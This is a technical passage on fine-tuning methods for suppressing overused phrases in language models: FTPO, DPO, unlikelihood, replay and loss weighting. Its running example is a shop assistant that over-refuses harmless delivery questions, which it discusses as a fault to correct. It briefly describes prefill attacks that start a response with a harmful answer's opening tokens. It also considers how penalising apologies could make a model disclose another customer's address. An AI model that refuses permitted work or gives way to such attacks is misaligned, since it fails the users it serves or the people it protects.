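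At each of these points, the sampler has all the data needed for a training example. In one example from the paper, the model has written "Once upon a time, Princess". The rejected token is "Elara", and the chosen tokens are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde", all plausible under the model's own probabilities. The published settings drop any example with fewer than four chosen tokens. They also reduce how often the most common rejected and chosen tokens appear, because a few patterns would otherwise make up most of the data.

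The sampler can still allow the unwanted phrase when no good alternative exists. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99, and the next best token, "Mural", has 0.0005. At s = 0.2, the sampler reduces "Tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely, so a min-p threshold of one tenth excludes it and the model writes "Tapestry".

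### The FTPO loss

The loss has three terms. The first compares each chosen token c with the rejected token r. Let Δ be c's logit minus r's, and let m be the lead that training aims for, which is 2 by default:

L_pref = Σ w · log(1 + e^(m − Δ)) / Σ w

Apart from the weights w, this is the CRINGE loss with a target lead added. The weight is (m − Δ)/m, clipped to the range 0 to 1. It is 1 while the chosen token is behind, shrinks as its lead grows, and reaches 0 when the lead reaches m, so the token then gets no further push.

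The other two terms hold logits near their values in the reference model. If d is a token's change in logit since training began, they are

L_target = average of max(|d| − τ, 0)² over the chosen and rejected tokens

L_rest = average of d² over all other tokens

The chosen and rejected tokens can move by up to τ = 0.5 without penalty. The full loss is L_pref + 0.05 · L_target + 0.4 · L_rest.

The calculation below uses the shop's four-token model, with "I'm" rejected and "You" and "To" chosen. The logits after training are invented, and FTPO requires more than two alternatives, but these simplifications keep the arithmetic short.

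| Token | Role | Logit before | Logit after | Lead over "I'm" before | Lead after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I'm | Rejected | 3 | 0.5 | | | 0.644 | 0.070 |
| You | Chosen | 2 | 2.8 | −1 | 2.3 | 0.237 | 0.700 |
| To | Chosen | 1 | 1.5 | −2 | 1.0 | 0.087 | 0.191 |
| Sure | Other | 0 | −0.1 | | | 0.032 | 0.039 |

Before training, both weights are 1, and the two comparisons contribute log(1 + e³) = 3.05 and log(1 + e⁴) = 4.02, which average 3.53. The other two terms are zero because the model has not changed yet.

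After training, "You" leads by more than 2, so it no longer contributes to L_pref. "To" is still short by 1, so L_pref is log(1 + e¹) = 1.31. "I'm" has moved by 2.5, which is 2.0 beyond the free range, and "You" has moved 0.3 beyond it. L_target is therefore (4 + 0.09 + 0)/3 = 1.36, which adds 0.07 to the loss. "Sure" adds 0.004, for a total of 1.39.

The preference term still pushes the logit of "I'm" down with a strength of 0.73, while the target term pulls it back with a strength of only 0.07. Once "To" also leads by 2, only the target term's pull remains.

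The target lead limits how rare the phrase has to become. A token that leads by 2 logits is e², or 7.4, times as likely as the rejected one. With four alternatives exactly at the target, the rejected token's probability is at most 1/(1 + 4 × 7.4), or 3.3%. Some of the phrase's remaining frequency therefore results from the design.

FTPO also differs from methods that use a KL penalty because it penalizes squared changes in logits. In the table, the probability of "Sure" rises from 0.032 to 0.039 although its logit hardly changes, because "I'm" loses so much probability. A KL penalty would penalize that rise. FTPO's penalty on "Sure" depends only on the change in its logit, which is small.

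L_rest constrains the vocabulary as a whole strongly, but any single token only weakly. With 100,000 other tokens, moving all of them by 3 logits adds 3.6 to the loss, whereas moving just one by 3 adds 0.00004. If "Unfortunately" is not among the chosen or rejected tokens, this term will do almost nothing to stop its logit from rising.

### FTPO against DPO

Paech and colleagues trained gemma-3-12b with FTPO and with DPO to suppress lists of up to 8,000 patterns. They trained only the last five layers and the output layer for one pass through the data, stopping once the chosen tokens won 85% of comparisons with the rejected ones. GPT-5 scored writing quality on 1,000 stories, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored much longer stories of about 30,000 tokens. Lexical diversity is relative to the original model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

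| Training | Patterns | Suppression | Writing quality | Long stories | Diversity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100.0 | 59.0% | 88.8% |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101.1 | 55.9% | 87.6% |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 97.7 | 56.5% | 88.0% |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95.1 | 59.2% | 88.9% |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91.0 | 54.1% | 84.7% |
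| DPO | 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 81.9 | 54.9% | 86.1% |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 73.9 | 57.1% | 86.4% |

FTPO did better than DPO on every measure at every list size. The difference in suppression was only two points for the longest list, but the DPO model lost 13 points of writing quality and about a quarter of its lexical diversity. With 2,000 patterns, the FTPO model lost 3.1 points on MMLU, and its long stories scored 3.8 points lower. These losses disappeared at 8,000 patterns, which is odd if the training caused them, and the paper doesn't explain why.

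Results on other models varied. With 1,000 patterns, FTPO achieved 89.5% suppression on Mistral-Small, and writing quality rose from 72.9 to 74.6. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, suppression was 66.4% and quality fell from 64.3 to 63.2. Llama was prone to repetition when trained on preferences, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer.

FTPO and DPO used the same single-token examples, although DPO took only one chosen token from each. The comparison is therefore good evidence for FTPO's loss, but it doesn't test whether training on one token is better than training on whole responses.

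The DPO results also depend on β, which was 0.1 in the table. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, Paech and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 1. At β = 1, DPO lost less than 1% of writing quality but suppressed only 74.7%, while FTPO suppressed 94.4% with a similarly small loss. In this comparison, which seems the fairest, most of DPO's disadvantage in quality disappears, but FTPO still leads by about 20 percentage points in suppression.

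In the DPO formula, β controls how quickly the gradient shrinks as the gap between the chosen and rejected tokens grows during training. After the gap has grown by 2 logits, the gradient keeps 90% of its initial strength at β = 0.1 and 24% at β = 1. A low β that works for whole responses, where the margin adds up over many tokens, therefore barely slows training on a single token. FTPO would also skip a pair in which the alternative already had a sufficient lead before training, whereas DPO starts every pair at full strength.

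### What each safeguard contributes

Paech and colleagues then changed FTPO's safeguards one at a time, using 10,000 examples and stopping when the chosen tokens won 95% of comparisons. The last three columns show the average change in logits from the reference model.

| Version | Suppression | Writing quality | Chosen | Rejected | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 84.5% | 67.9 | +1.23 | −3.93 | −0.26 |
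| No margin cut-off | 98.2% | 19.6 | +1.48 | −7.02 | −0.35 |
| No target term | 94.5% | 39.7 | −2.91 | −8.31 | −3.17 |
| Strong target term | 55.9% | 69.7 | +1.18 | −1.50 | +0.07 |

To remove the cut-off, they raised the target lead from 2 to 16. An alternative would then have to be almost nine million times as likely as the rejected token before training stopped widening the gap. The model ended up repeating single words. Its 98.2% suppression means little, since such text contains hardly any phrases.

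In Paech and colleagues' table, removing the cut-off lowered writing quality by 71%, from the untouched model's 67.8 to 19.6, and removing the target term lowered it by about 42%. The cut-off is therefore the more important of the two safeguards, although the model needs both. The paper's text differs from the table and attributes the 71% loss to removing the target term.

Strengthening the target term from 0.05 to 0.4 protected quality but limited how much the model learned. By the end of training, the chosen tokens won only 74% of comparisons, and almost half of the banned patterns remained. Paech and colleagues didn't vary the number of alternatives, so it is unclear how much of FTPO's advantage comes from having several.

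### When users ask for the phrase

A user may have a good reason to want a banned phrase. Paech and colleagues tested whether such phrases remain available, using the story prompts mentioned earlier, which ask for a banned phrase exactly three times. With the sampler at a strength of 0.4, the phrase remained fully available on request, while ordinary stories contained 90% fewer banned patterns. They report that FTPO also suppresses the patterns in ordinary writing but allows them when the context requires it.

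The size of the logit changes suggests why. In the default run above, training widened the gap between chosen and rejected tokens by about 5.2 logits. In the tapestry example, "Tapestry" starts 7.6 logits ahead of "Mural", so after a shift of that size it would still be about 11 times as likely as "Mural". A phrase that the model uses only out of habit has a much smaller lead, which training removes.

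This is an easy test of legitimate use, though, because the prompt contains the phrase. A request to the shop's model for another customer's home address doesn't include the words of the refusal. The model has to produce them based on the situation alone, which the story test doesn't measure.

### How far the evidence reaches

Paech and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed machine learning conference, but they tested their own method, only on creative writing, and used language models as judges. The first author also created the long-story benchmark. Most of the stories were generated from the same prompt collection as the training data, excluding the training prompts. A smaller test on 96 prompts from another source gave similar results. Human readers haven't confirmed the quality scores, and Paech and colleagues list this as future work.

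There is some evidence that FTPO didn't simply replace old clichés with new ones. In a comparison of the words overused by many models and several human authors, the FTPO version of gemma-3-12b was closer to the human authors than any other model tested was.

The main successor so far, Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026), targets loops rather than clichés. It applies the method to small reasoning models that get stuck repeating a passage such as "Wait, let me reconsider" until they run out of space. The program finds a passage that repeats at least four times, goes back to the first token of the first repeat, and collects up to 20 alternatives to it. Training reduced the share of looping answers from 10.2% to 1.4% on an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B and from 22.9% to 1% on Qwen3.5-4B. Scores on other tests also rose, because the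 models now reached answers that looping had previously prevented.

These large effects on a different problem make it less likely that FTPO works only for story clichés. They aren't an independent replication, however, because FTPO's first author, Sam Paech, also wrote the Liquid AI report.

In 2025, Paech and colleagues found that FTPO could continue until the chosen tokens won nearly every comparison with little damage, while writing quality under DPO dropped sharply once they won more than 40%. Liquid AI's newer work weakens the claim about FTPO. It stops training at 35% and warns that training longer often damaged the model and created new loops. Liquid AI also trains more of the model's weights, which may be part of the reason. A stopping point that works for one task is therefore not a safe default for another.

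Liquid AI also found that a second round of training helped, because after the first set of tokens stopped starting loops, other tokens began starting them elsewhere. This supports the earlier suggestion that the shop collect a fresh sample of replies after its first round.

### Applying it to the shop's refusal

FTPO suits a name like "Elara" because the first token almost identifies the phrase. But the shop's refusal begins with "I", at least under the tokenizer assumed earlier, so rejecting that token would also discourage "I can help with that". The shop could instead start the match later and reject "sorry" after "I'm", using only prompts that don't need an apology. The model could then still write "I'm happy to help".

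Someone would have to check the alternatives, because the sampler selects them by probability, regardless of what follows. After "I'm", they may well include "afraid" or "unable", and training on those would produce a new stock refusal. It would be better to remove them from the chosen tokens and, if they are common, add them to the rejected ones. The published settings also discard any reply that a refusal detector flags. This filter makes sense when collecting stories, but the shop would have to switch the detector off or lose the examples it needs.

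The shop would also go beyond what Paech and colleagues tested. Their published list of 2,000 patterns consists of single words and two- or three-word sequences. They suppressed a whole sentence pattern, "It's not X, it's Y", but only with the sampler.

Changing the first token is most likely to be enough for the 900 bad refusals that went on to give correct instructions. The other 360 stopped at the apology, and FTPO doesn't teach the model what to write instead, so these cases still need supervised training on complete answers.

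## Adding supervised replay and setting the weights

Supervised replay preserves the rest of the model's behaviour while the other losses suppress the phrase. For the shop, the replay examples would include correct refusals, expressions of sympathy and good answers to delivery questions. A supervised term on the chosen response can't replace these examples, because it covers only the prompts in the preference pairs.

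### What replay protects

Replay mainly protects behaviour that resembles its examples. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to decline questions about the 1986 Challenger disaster and answer everything else as before. Their first replay set covered nearby topics such as the shuttle Columbia. After training with it, the model answered 87% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 86% before. But its accuracy on other facts about the Challenger shuttle, such as the year of the shuttle's first flight, fell from 44% to 0%.

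They then used a broader set that included facts about the shuttle, and accuracy on new questions about the shuttle was 36%. The broader set also had more varied questions about the disaster, so replay may not account for all of the improvement. General knowledge was about the same in both runs, so a developer who measured only that would have missed the damage. The shop's nearest equivalent of the shuttle questions is "I'm sorry to hear that", which shares its first three tokens with the unwanted phrase.

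Similar wording can matter as well as similar subjects. For example, the broader set paired "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" with a question about how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. Leaving out such questions lowered average retained accuracy from 50.5% to 48.5%, while leaving out general knowledge questions lowered it only to 50.0%. These differences may be partly noise, because removing the questions that shared words with the forbidden ones raised the score on questions of that kind from 62% to 68%.

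Peleg and colleagues also paired each replay question with a forbidden question of the same form. Without the pairing, retained accuracy fell to 48.0%. The shop could pair "How do I change my delivery address?" with "What is my neighbour's delivery address?", which the model should refuse to answer.

Replay can't teach the model what to write in place of the phrase. In Yoon and colleagues' negation experiment, all three training methods included a KL penalty that held the model to its old answers on the original questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" Accuracy on those questions stayed within a point of the untouched model's 21.9%, and the average over four general tests fell by at most 1.1 points. But the penalty didn't cover the negated questions, where about half of the new answers under unlikelihood and DPO were the wrong kind.

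Replay sometimes improves answers to questions outside the replayed examples. *Replay What Matters* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for making Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget facts about celebrities, and scored the model's replies to questions about those celebrities for readability, helpfulness and truthfulness. Adding replay to NPO raised the score from 34.0 to more than 71, but adding it to gradient ascent lowered the score from 40.7 to 27.0 or 33.5, depending on the kind of replay. The shop therefore shouldn't rely on replay to fix its new delivery answers.

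### Where the answers come from

Developers can take replay answers from the original training data or have the reference model write them. The original data is convenient for a team that still has it, but the model may have learned the apology from it, so the team has to remove the unwanted uses.

It may also contain answers that the model never learned. The results below come from the runs with the narrower replay set. Two methods trained the model on the correct answers with cross-entropy, and the other two trained it to match its own original probabilities. JensUn++ is the new method, and JensUn is an earlier one by some of the same researchers.

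| Method | Replay target | Replay questions | New questions, same topics | More distant topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.7% | 36.0% | 47.6% |
| Gradient ascent | Correct answers | 44.9% | 13.6% | 18.8% |
| NPO | Correct answers | 76.5% | 20.8% | 38.0% |
| JensUn | Original probabilities | 26.9% | 36.0% | 43.2% |
| JensUn++ | Original probabilities | 24.1% | 32.0% | 43.2% |

The NPO model learned many answers it hadn't known, while its accuracy on new questions about the same topics fell by 15 points. A developer who tested it only on the replay questions would have concluded that replay had improved the model. The methods also differ in how they suppress the forbidden facts, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the replay target. But it gives good reason to prefer to replay answers the model already gives, and to test on questions outside the replay set. The shop's 2,400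 good replies come from its own model, so they are answers of this kind.

### Cross-entropy or KL

Cross-entropy replay trains on one answer at a time, whereas a KL penalty compares the model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary with the reference model's. If a token has probability p now and had probability p₀ in the reference model, the pushes on its logit are

- cross-entropy: 1 − p if it is the next token in the stored answer, and −p otherwise
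- KL: p₀ − p

This is the KL divergence that weights each token by its old probability. The drift measure introduced at the start weights each token by its new probability and has a different gradient.

Suppose a customer asks for someone else's address, and the reference model begins its reply with "I'm" 80% of the time.

| Present probability of "I'm" | Push from a stored answer that begins "I'm" | Push from KL |
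|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| 0.8 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

KL stops pushing once the probability returns to its old value, while cross-entropy on this one answer keeps pushing it towards 1. The difference disappears on average if the developer samples many answers from the reference model. About 80% of them will begin with "I'm", so the average push is 0.8(1 − p) − 0.2p, or 0.8 − p, the same as KL. Replay answers should therefore come from ordinary sampling, because always taking the reference model's most likely answer would break this equality and make the replies more uniform.

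KL also preserves the reference model's faults. On a delivery question, it would push "I'm" back towards its old probability of 0.644, counteracting the suppression. It is therefore suitable only for prompts where the reference model's replies were acceptable. With cross-entropy, a person can discard the bad answers before training.

*Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues, 2021) was an early work to combine unlikelihood and KL. It trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, to handle negation. For an input such as "Humans have a rational soul" followed by "Humans do not have a rational ___", the unlikelihood loss penalised "soul". When the second sentence had no negation, a KL term kept the model's prediction close to that of the original BERT. Each loss used 20,000 examples.

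The table averages their results over four sets of factual statements:

| Training | Wrong answers to negated statements | Correct answers to original statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 17.1% |
| KL only | 8.0% | 17.2% |
| Unlikelihood and KL | 3.9% | 17.3% |

The KL-only control produced about a fifth of the improvement without any penalty. But there was no run with unlikelihood alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much KL protected the original answers. In a separate attempt, penalising the word without the first sentence for context gave poor results on both kinds of statement. A penalty needs a context that makes the word wrong, just as the shop's penalty needs a question that the model should answer.

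Later fine-tuning may undo the earlier training. After fine-tuning on a small reasoning dataset, the modified BERT scored nine points higher than ordinary BERT on examples with negation, but after fine-tuning on two large ones, its lead was less than two points. Hosseini and colleagues suspected that the model had forgotten what it had learned. Mixing both losses into the later training didn't help. The shop should therefore check for the phrase again after any further fine-tuning.

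Pang and colleagues compare the two kinds of replay more directly. They measure retained knowledge by a score on questions about related people, on which the untouched model scored 87.6. SimNPO is a version of NPO without a reference model.

| Suppression loss | No replay | With cross-entropy | With KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 79.8 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
| NPO | 75.1 | 76.5 | 77.6 |
| SimNPO | 76.5 | 79.5 | 77.1 |

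Cross-entropy helped in all three cases and KL in two, but most of the loss remained with either one. Replay also weakened suppression in some cases. With NPO, the score for facts the model should have forgotten rose from 40.3 without replay to about 46 with either kind. Neither kind of replay was clearly better. For the shop, cross-entropy on checked replies makes sense for refusals and sympathy, and a KL penalty could cover a broad sample of everyday questions that nobody has time to check.

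### Alternating negative and positive updates

He and Glass (2019) gave the first clear example of combining suppression with replay. They trained small dialogue models on technical-support chats (Ubuntu), telephone conversations (Switchboard) and film subtitles (OpenSubtitles). They then wrote 500 malicious sentences, such as "you are stupid", for training and 500 similar ones for testing.

For each sentence, a search program looked for an input that would make the model likely to reply with it. The sentence counted as a hit if its probability was above a threshold based on the model's average for ordinary replies. On Ubuntu and OpenSubtitles every word had to pass the threshold, while on Switchboard the average over the words did. Training then repeated two updates until the sentence was no longer a hit:

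1. Lower the log-probability of the malicious sentence given that input.
2. Take an ordinary example from the original training data and raise the log-probability of its reply.

The program went through the list 20 times and searched for a new input each time.

The negative update uses gradient ascent rather than unlikelihood, so it doesn't weaken as the sentence becomes rare. The threshold provides the stopping point that the loss lacks. With small steps, alternating the updates has nearly the same effect as adding the losses, but alternating makes it easy to stop penalising one sentence while continuing with another.

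He and Glass also added automatic paraphrases to the training list, for a total of 1,000 or 2,500 sentences.

| Data | Sentences penalised | Hits in the training list | Hits in the test list | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | None | 16.4% | 12.6% | 59.5 |
| | 500 | 0% | 2% | 60.4 |
| | 2,500 | 0.04% | 0% | 62.1 |
| Switchboard | None | 27.8% | 27.6% | 42.8 |
| | 500 | 3.8% | 13.4% | 42.9 |
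| | 2,500 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 43.5 |
| OpenSubtitles | None | 40.7% | 36.6% | 70.8 |
| | 500 | 5.8% | 12.2% | 77.9 |
| | 2,500 | 4.8% | 6% | 74.1 |

On Ubuntu, hits on sentences outside the training list fell from 12.6% to 2%, and to 0% with all the paraphrases, while perplexity rose from 59.5 to 62.1. Paraphrases helped even more on Switchboard, where the model trained on 500 sentences still had many hits on the test list. These results support penalising several wordings of the shop's refusal, and the increase in perplexity was small. On OpenSubtitles, perplexity fell to 68.8 after training on 1,000 sentences, so changes of a few points on that dataset may mean little.

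The hit rates measure what a model could do given the worst input the program could find. The models hardly changed in ordinary use. When He and Glass compared the ten most likely replies to an input before and after training, more than 90% were the same.

Even with replay, the model sometimes gave common words such as "you" and "are" low probabilities in ordinary text because they appear in so many insults. This happened especially when the replay weight was small. He and Glass fixed it by exempting six words and the end-of-sentence marker from the penalty, so that only "hate" was penalized in "i hate you".

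The end marker caused problems again when they used the method against overused replies. Every penalised reply ended with the marker, so the model began to write long, ungrammatical sentences. Removing the marker's penalty entirely made replies extremely short, so they reduced it to a tenth instead. This cut the most common reply on Switchboard from 37.4% of output to 12.4%, while perplexity stayed at 42.8. A stricter setting cut this share to 9.8%, about the same as in the human replies, but raised perplexity to 44.3. Human raters preferred the new model's replies twice as often as the old one's, though nearly half of the comparisons were ties. Some of the new replies were unrelated to the question.

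He and Glass provide good evidence that the combination works. They don't report results at different replay weights, so their evidence about how much replay contributes is weaker.

### Using all three terms

None of these studies trains the same model with and without each of the three terms in the combined objective, though the closest work makes part of that comparison.

*DPPO: Direct Preference and Penalization Optimization* (Sun, 2025), an unreviewed student project at Stanford, adds penalties to DPO. Sun started from the observation that the rejected responses in a public dataset usually come from other models. When the model in training gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, DPPO also penalises the reference model's own most likely response to that prompt. The penalty takes one of three forms, one of which is unlikelihood.

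Sun started with a supervised model of 0.5 billion parameters and trained it further on 60,000 preference pairs. A larger reward model then compared the model's replies from before and after this training.

| Training | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DPO | 75.9% |
| DPO with unlikelihood | 89.8% |
| DPO with unlikelihood, then DPO alone | 97.7% |

The gain from the penalty is large and consistent with the argument for training on a model's own mistakes. But the objective had no replay term and only the reward model scored the responses, so the 97.7% win rate could hide the kind of damage that replay is meant to prevent. The project also didn't check whether the penalised responses were bad or measure how often any phrase appeared. Sun found that an unlikelihood weight of 0.1 worked best and reports that too strong a penalty can destabilise training or reduce quality.

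Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, replaced the pairwise comparison with two separate losses. Cross-entropy raises the wanted response and NPO lowers the unwanted one. They add replay on ordinary instructions, so the full loss is

L = 0.2 · (L_wanted + L_NPO) + 0.8 · L_replay

They split the pair because DPO's gradient on the wanted response shrinks as the margin grows. The cross-entropy step always has a weight of 1, so it keeps raising the probability of the wanted response until it is close to 1.

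They wanted more refusals of dangerous requests, whereas the shop wants fewer refusals of harmless ones. They report that their method stayed robust against attacks that start the model's response with the beginning of a harmful answer. They trained for this by placing the first few tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. The shop could do the reverse by training the model to continue with the instructions after "I'm sorry, but". That would help when the model still starts to refuse, though it would be wise to apply cross-entropy only to the instructions so that the apology doesn't become more likely.

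The October 2026 comparison by Yoon and colleagues is the best controlled, but it tested each method separately, so it doesn't show whether unlikelihood and DPO would work better together. Since both often led to the wrong kind of answer, combining them might not fix that.

Their own method takes the change that the word "not" already makes to the model's logits and enlarges it until another answer is clearly more likely than the original. It then trains the model to match the resulting probabilities. The model changed its answer 96.6% of the time, 99.9% of the new answers were the right kind, and diversity was 86.5%. This suggests that a set of plausible replacements can help more than another penalty. FTPO uses several chosen tokens for a similar reason.

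The shop would need only four runs on the same data for a useful test: replay alone, replay with unlikelihood, replay with the pair loss, and all three together. The replay-only run is necessary because extra training can change how often the phrase appears even without a penalty.

### Normalising the losses

The effect of the penalty weight depends on how many tokens the code averages the unlikelihood loss over. Suppose a batch has 10,000 tokens and the loss applies to 8 of them. Averaging over those 8 gives each one a weight of 1/8, while averaging over the entire batch gives each one 1/10,000, which is 0.0008 times as much. A developer who expects the first method but whose code uses the second would need to raise the penalty weight from 1 to 1,250 to get the intended strength.

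Each loss should therefore be divided by its own count of active positions. If that count comes from the current batch, a penalised token gets a weight of 1 when it is the only one in the batch and 1/40 when there are 40. Dividing by the average count over many batches avoids these jumps.

Replay has the opposite problem, because every token counts toward its loss. In a 200-token reply, the first token gets 0.5% of the weight, although suppression does most of its damage at the opening. Peleg and colleagues give the first token half of the total weight and divide the rest equally among the others. They reason that a wrong first token leads the model to generate a different reply, so it never reaches the tokens that training protected.

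DPO usually sums token log-probabilities over the response instead of averaging them, and it multiplies the weight on each response by β. Sun used β = 0.01, so each chosen and rejected response began with a weight of 0.005. The unlikelihood loss was probably stronger than the DPO loss, even though its weight was 0.1 and DPO's was 1, at least on prompts where the model clearly preferred the rejected response.

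Correct normalisation isn't enough. Yoon and colleagues gave unlikelihood a weight of 0.01 and KL a weight of 4, yet the model changed 99.95% of its answers. A KL penalty has no gradient at the start, when the two models are identical, so weighting it 400 times as heavily had no effect then. They also used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. Multiplying the whole loss by 100 therefore makes almost no difference, and only the ratio between the gradients matters. In the first steps, the unlikelihood term provided the only gradient, and AdamW would have scaled it up to a full step despite its small weight.

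### Balancing the gradients

Comparing gradients directly avoids much of this confusion. Peleg and colleagues, in July 2026, measured how strongly each loss pushes on the logits and scaled the suppression loss by

α = |g_replay| / (|g_suppression| + 0.00001)

where |g| is the length of the gradient. They then multiplied the scaled loss by a fixed weight, 0.33 in their main experiments with the small Llama model. The two gradients below are invented.

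| Stage | Suppression gradient | Replay gradient | Ratio with a fixed weight of 0.33 | α | Ratio after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.6 | 0.03 | 6.6 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Late | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 5 | 0.33 |

With a fixed weight, suppression dominates early in training and replay dominates later, whereas balancing keeps their ratio constant. The program skips the scaling while either loss is below 0.00001. Otherwise, α would be zero at the first step, when replay has no gradient, and training would never begin.

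Unlikelihood is safe for phrase suppression largely because its gradient shrinks as the phrase becomes rare. Balancing puts that safety at risk late in training, when it multiplies the small gradient by five, as the late row shows. Capping α at 1 would let the gradient keep shrinking and still limit suppression early in training. Nobody has tested this cap on phrases, but it is easy to add.

Peleg and colleagues' results suggest that balancing makes forgetting last longer and the learning rate easier to choose, but does not protect other behaviour much better, although they call it essential. Without balancing, the model failed to forget at the usual learning rate. At a learning rate 13 times higher, it forgot everything and retained 49.8% accuracy, compared with 50.5% with balancing. It also did slightly better than the balanced model on questions about the Challenger shuttle. Balancing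 showed a clear advantage after they trained both models again on replay questions, when forbidden knowledge returned for 44% of the facts without balancing and 16% with it.

Gradients of equal length can also conflict to different degrees. In one plain gradient step with penalty weight a, the replay loss changes in proportion to

−(|g_r|² + a · g_r·g_u)

where g_r and g_u are the replay and unlikelihood gradients on the model's weights. If their dot product is negative, the replay loss starts to rise once a exceeds |g_r|² / |g_r·g_u|. If |g_r|² is 0.04, the limit is 2 for a dot product of −0.02 but only 0.4 for one of −0.1. The logit gradients that Peleg and colleagues use are almost free to compute, but they can't reveal this conflict, because the logits for the two losses belong to different examples. It takes separate backward passes through the model to measure it, which a developer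 could afford every few hundred steps.

### How much replay to use

Researchers have chosen quite different proportions:

| Study | Suppression | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| He and Glass | One negative update | One ordinary update, with a weight of 0.1 or 1 |
| Hosseini and colleagues | 20,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
| Zhao and colleagues | Weight of 0.2 | Weight of 0.8 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Weight of 0.01 or 1 | One original question per negated one, with a weight of 4 |
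| Peleg and colleagues | Gradient one third as large as replay's | As many examples as for suppression |

These settings worked, but none of the studies varied replay's share of the batch on its own. Peleg and colleagues did vary the replay weight, and its effect differed so much between losses that a weight that suits one is a poor guide to another. With NPO, raising the weight from 0.5 to 3 increased retained accuracy from 17.8% to 39.8% and reduced the share of forbidden facts that the model still revealed from 20% to 12%. Raising it further to 5 added only one point of accuracy, and the share of facts revealed went back to 20%. With JensUn, weights from 0.25 to 2 made almost no difference. With gradient ascent, the share of facts revealed went from 68% to 0%, then to 4% and 60%, as the weight rose from 0.5 to 5.

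The learning rate had a larger effect in some cases. Raising it from one millionth to two millionths for JensUn++ reduced the share of facts revealed from 96% to 4%, so the learning rate should be tuned before the weights.

Increasing the share of replay examples differs from increasing the replay weight because more examples make the replay gradient less noisy. The shop's combined training sets have 900 suppression pairs and 2,350 replay examples, of which 350 are correct refusals. A random batch of 16 would contain 1.7 correct refusals on average, and about one batch in six would contain none. Reserving two places in every batch for correct refusals prevents this.

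Replaying the examples that the model finds hardest may also help. Pang and colleagues tried this with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own replies. They stored low-scoring attempts from early in training and reused them later. In an experiment on forgetting the Harry Potter books, this raised the score for retained knowledge from 46.3 to 56.2, while storing attempts at random brought little or no gain. The method added 5–11% to training time. The gain on the celebrity test was only 0.4 points, and nobody has tested the idea with supervised replay. Still, the shop could check its replay prompts every few hundred steps and more often replay those where the model's replies have got worse.

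### A tuning procedure

1. Choose the retention limit before training, and set aside validation prompts that are in neither the training set nor the final test. The shop might require the model to keep 97% of its correct refusals.
2. Train with replay alone and record the results, including how often the phrase appears.
3. Divide each loss by its own average number of active positions, and check the result by hand on one small batch.
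4. Add unlikelihood at a moderate weight and find a learning rate that reduces the phrase without obvious damage.
5. Measure the gradients of both losses over about a hundred batches. If replay uses KL, wait until the model has drifted a little. Set the penalty weight so that its gradient is about a third of replay's.
6. Raise the weight about threefold at a time, starting from the original model in each run. In the dialogue experiments of Li, Roller and colleagues, tenfold steps each raised perplexity by between 0.5 and 2 points.
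7. Stop when a run breaks the limit, and keep the setting before it.

Peleg and colleagues chose their settings similarly. They looked for models whose general replies scored at least 40% in comparisons with the original model's, where 50% means equal quality. If retained accuracy was also high, they preferred a model that revealed less than 4% of the forbidden facts over one with slightly better retention.

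For the shop, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Penalty weight | Delivery questions that get the refusal | Correct refusals kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 11% | 98% |
| 1 | 4% | 95% |
| 3 | 2% | 86% |

With a limit of 97%, the shop would choose 0.3. Raising it to 1 removes another seven points of bad refusals but also three points of correct ones. That three-point loss is only three replies out of 100 validation refusals, so it needs checking on a larger sample before anyone relies on it.

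If 11% is still too many, the shop should read the remaining failures before raising the weight. If the model is refusing in different words, the penalty should include paraphrases. If the new openings are poor, the natural next step is to add the pair loss, starting at a low weight and under the same limit. If correct refusals are disappearing, the shop should add more of them to the replay set.

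## Removing refusal wording while keeping the refusals that are needed

Penalising an apology can also change whether the model refuses. When someone asks the shop's model for a neighbour's address, a reply that begins "I'm sorry, but" is almost always a refusal. A model that no longer begins that way might refuse more politely, or it might give out the address. The shop wants its model to word refusals differently and stop refusing harmless questions, but still refuse when that protects other customers.

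### Why the opening matters so much

A language model chooses each token to fit the ones before it, so the first few words narrow down what can follow. The chance of a refusal is a sum over the possible openings, where each opening contributes its own probability times the chance that a reply beginning that way turns out to be a refusal. Here are some invented numbers for a customer who asks for a neighbour's address:

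| Opening | Chance that the reply refuses | Share before training | Share after a penalty alone | Share after a penalty with a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but" | 99% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| "Other customers' addresses" | 95% | 8% | 72% | 88% |
| "The address is" | 5% | 2% | 18% | 2% |
| Refusals overall | | 97% | 79% | 94% |

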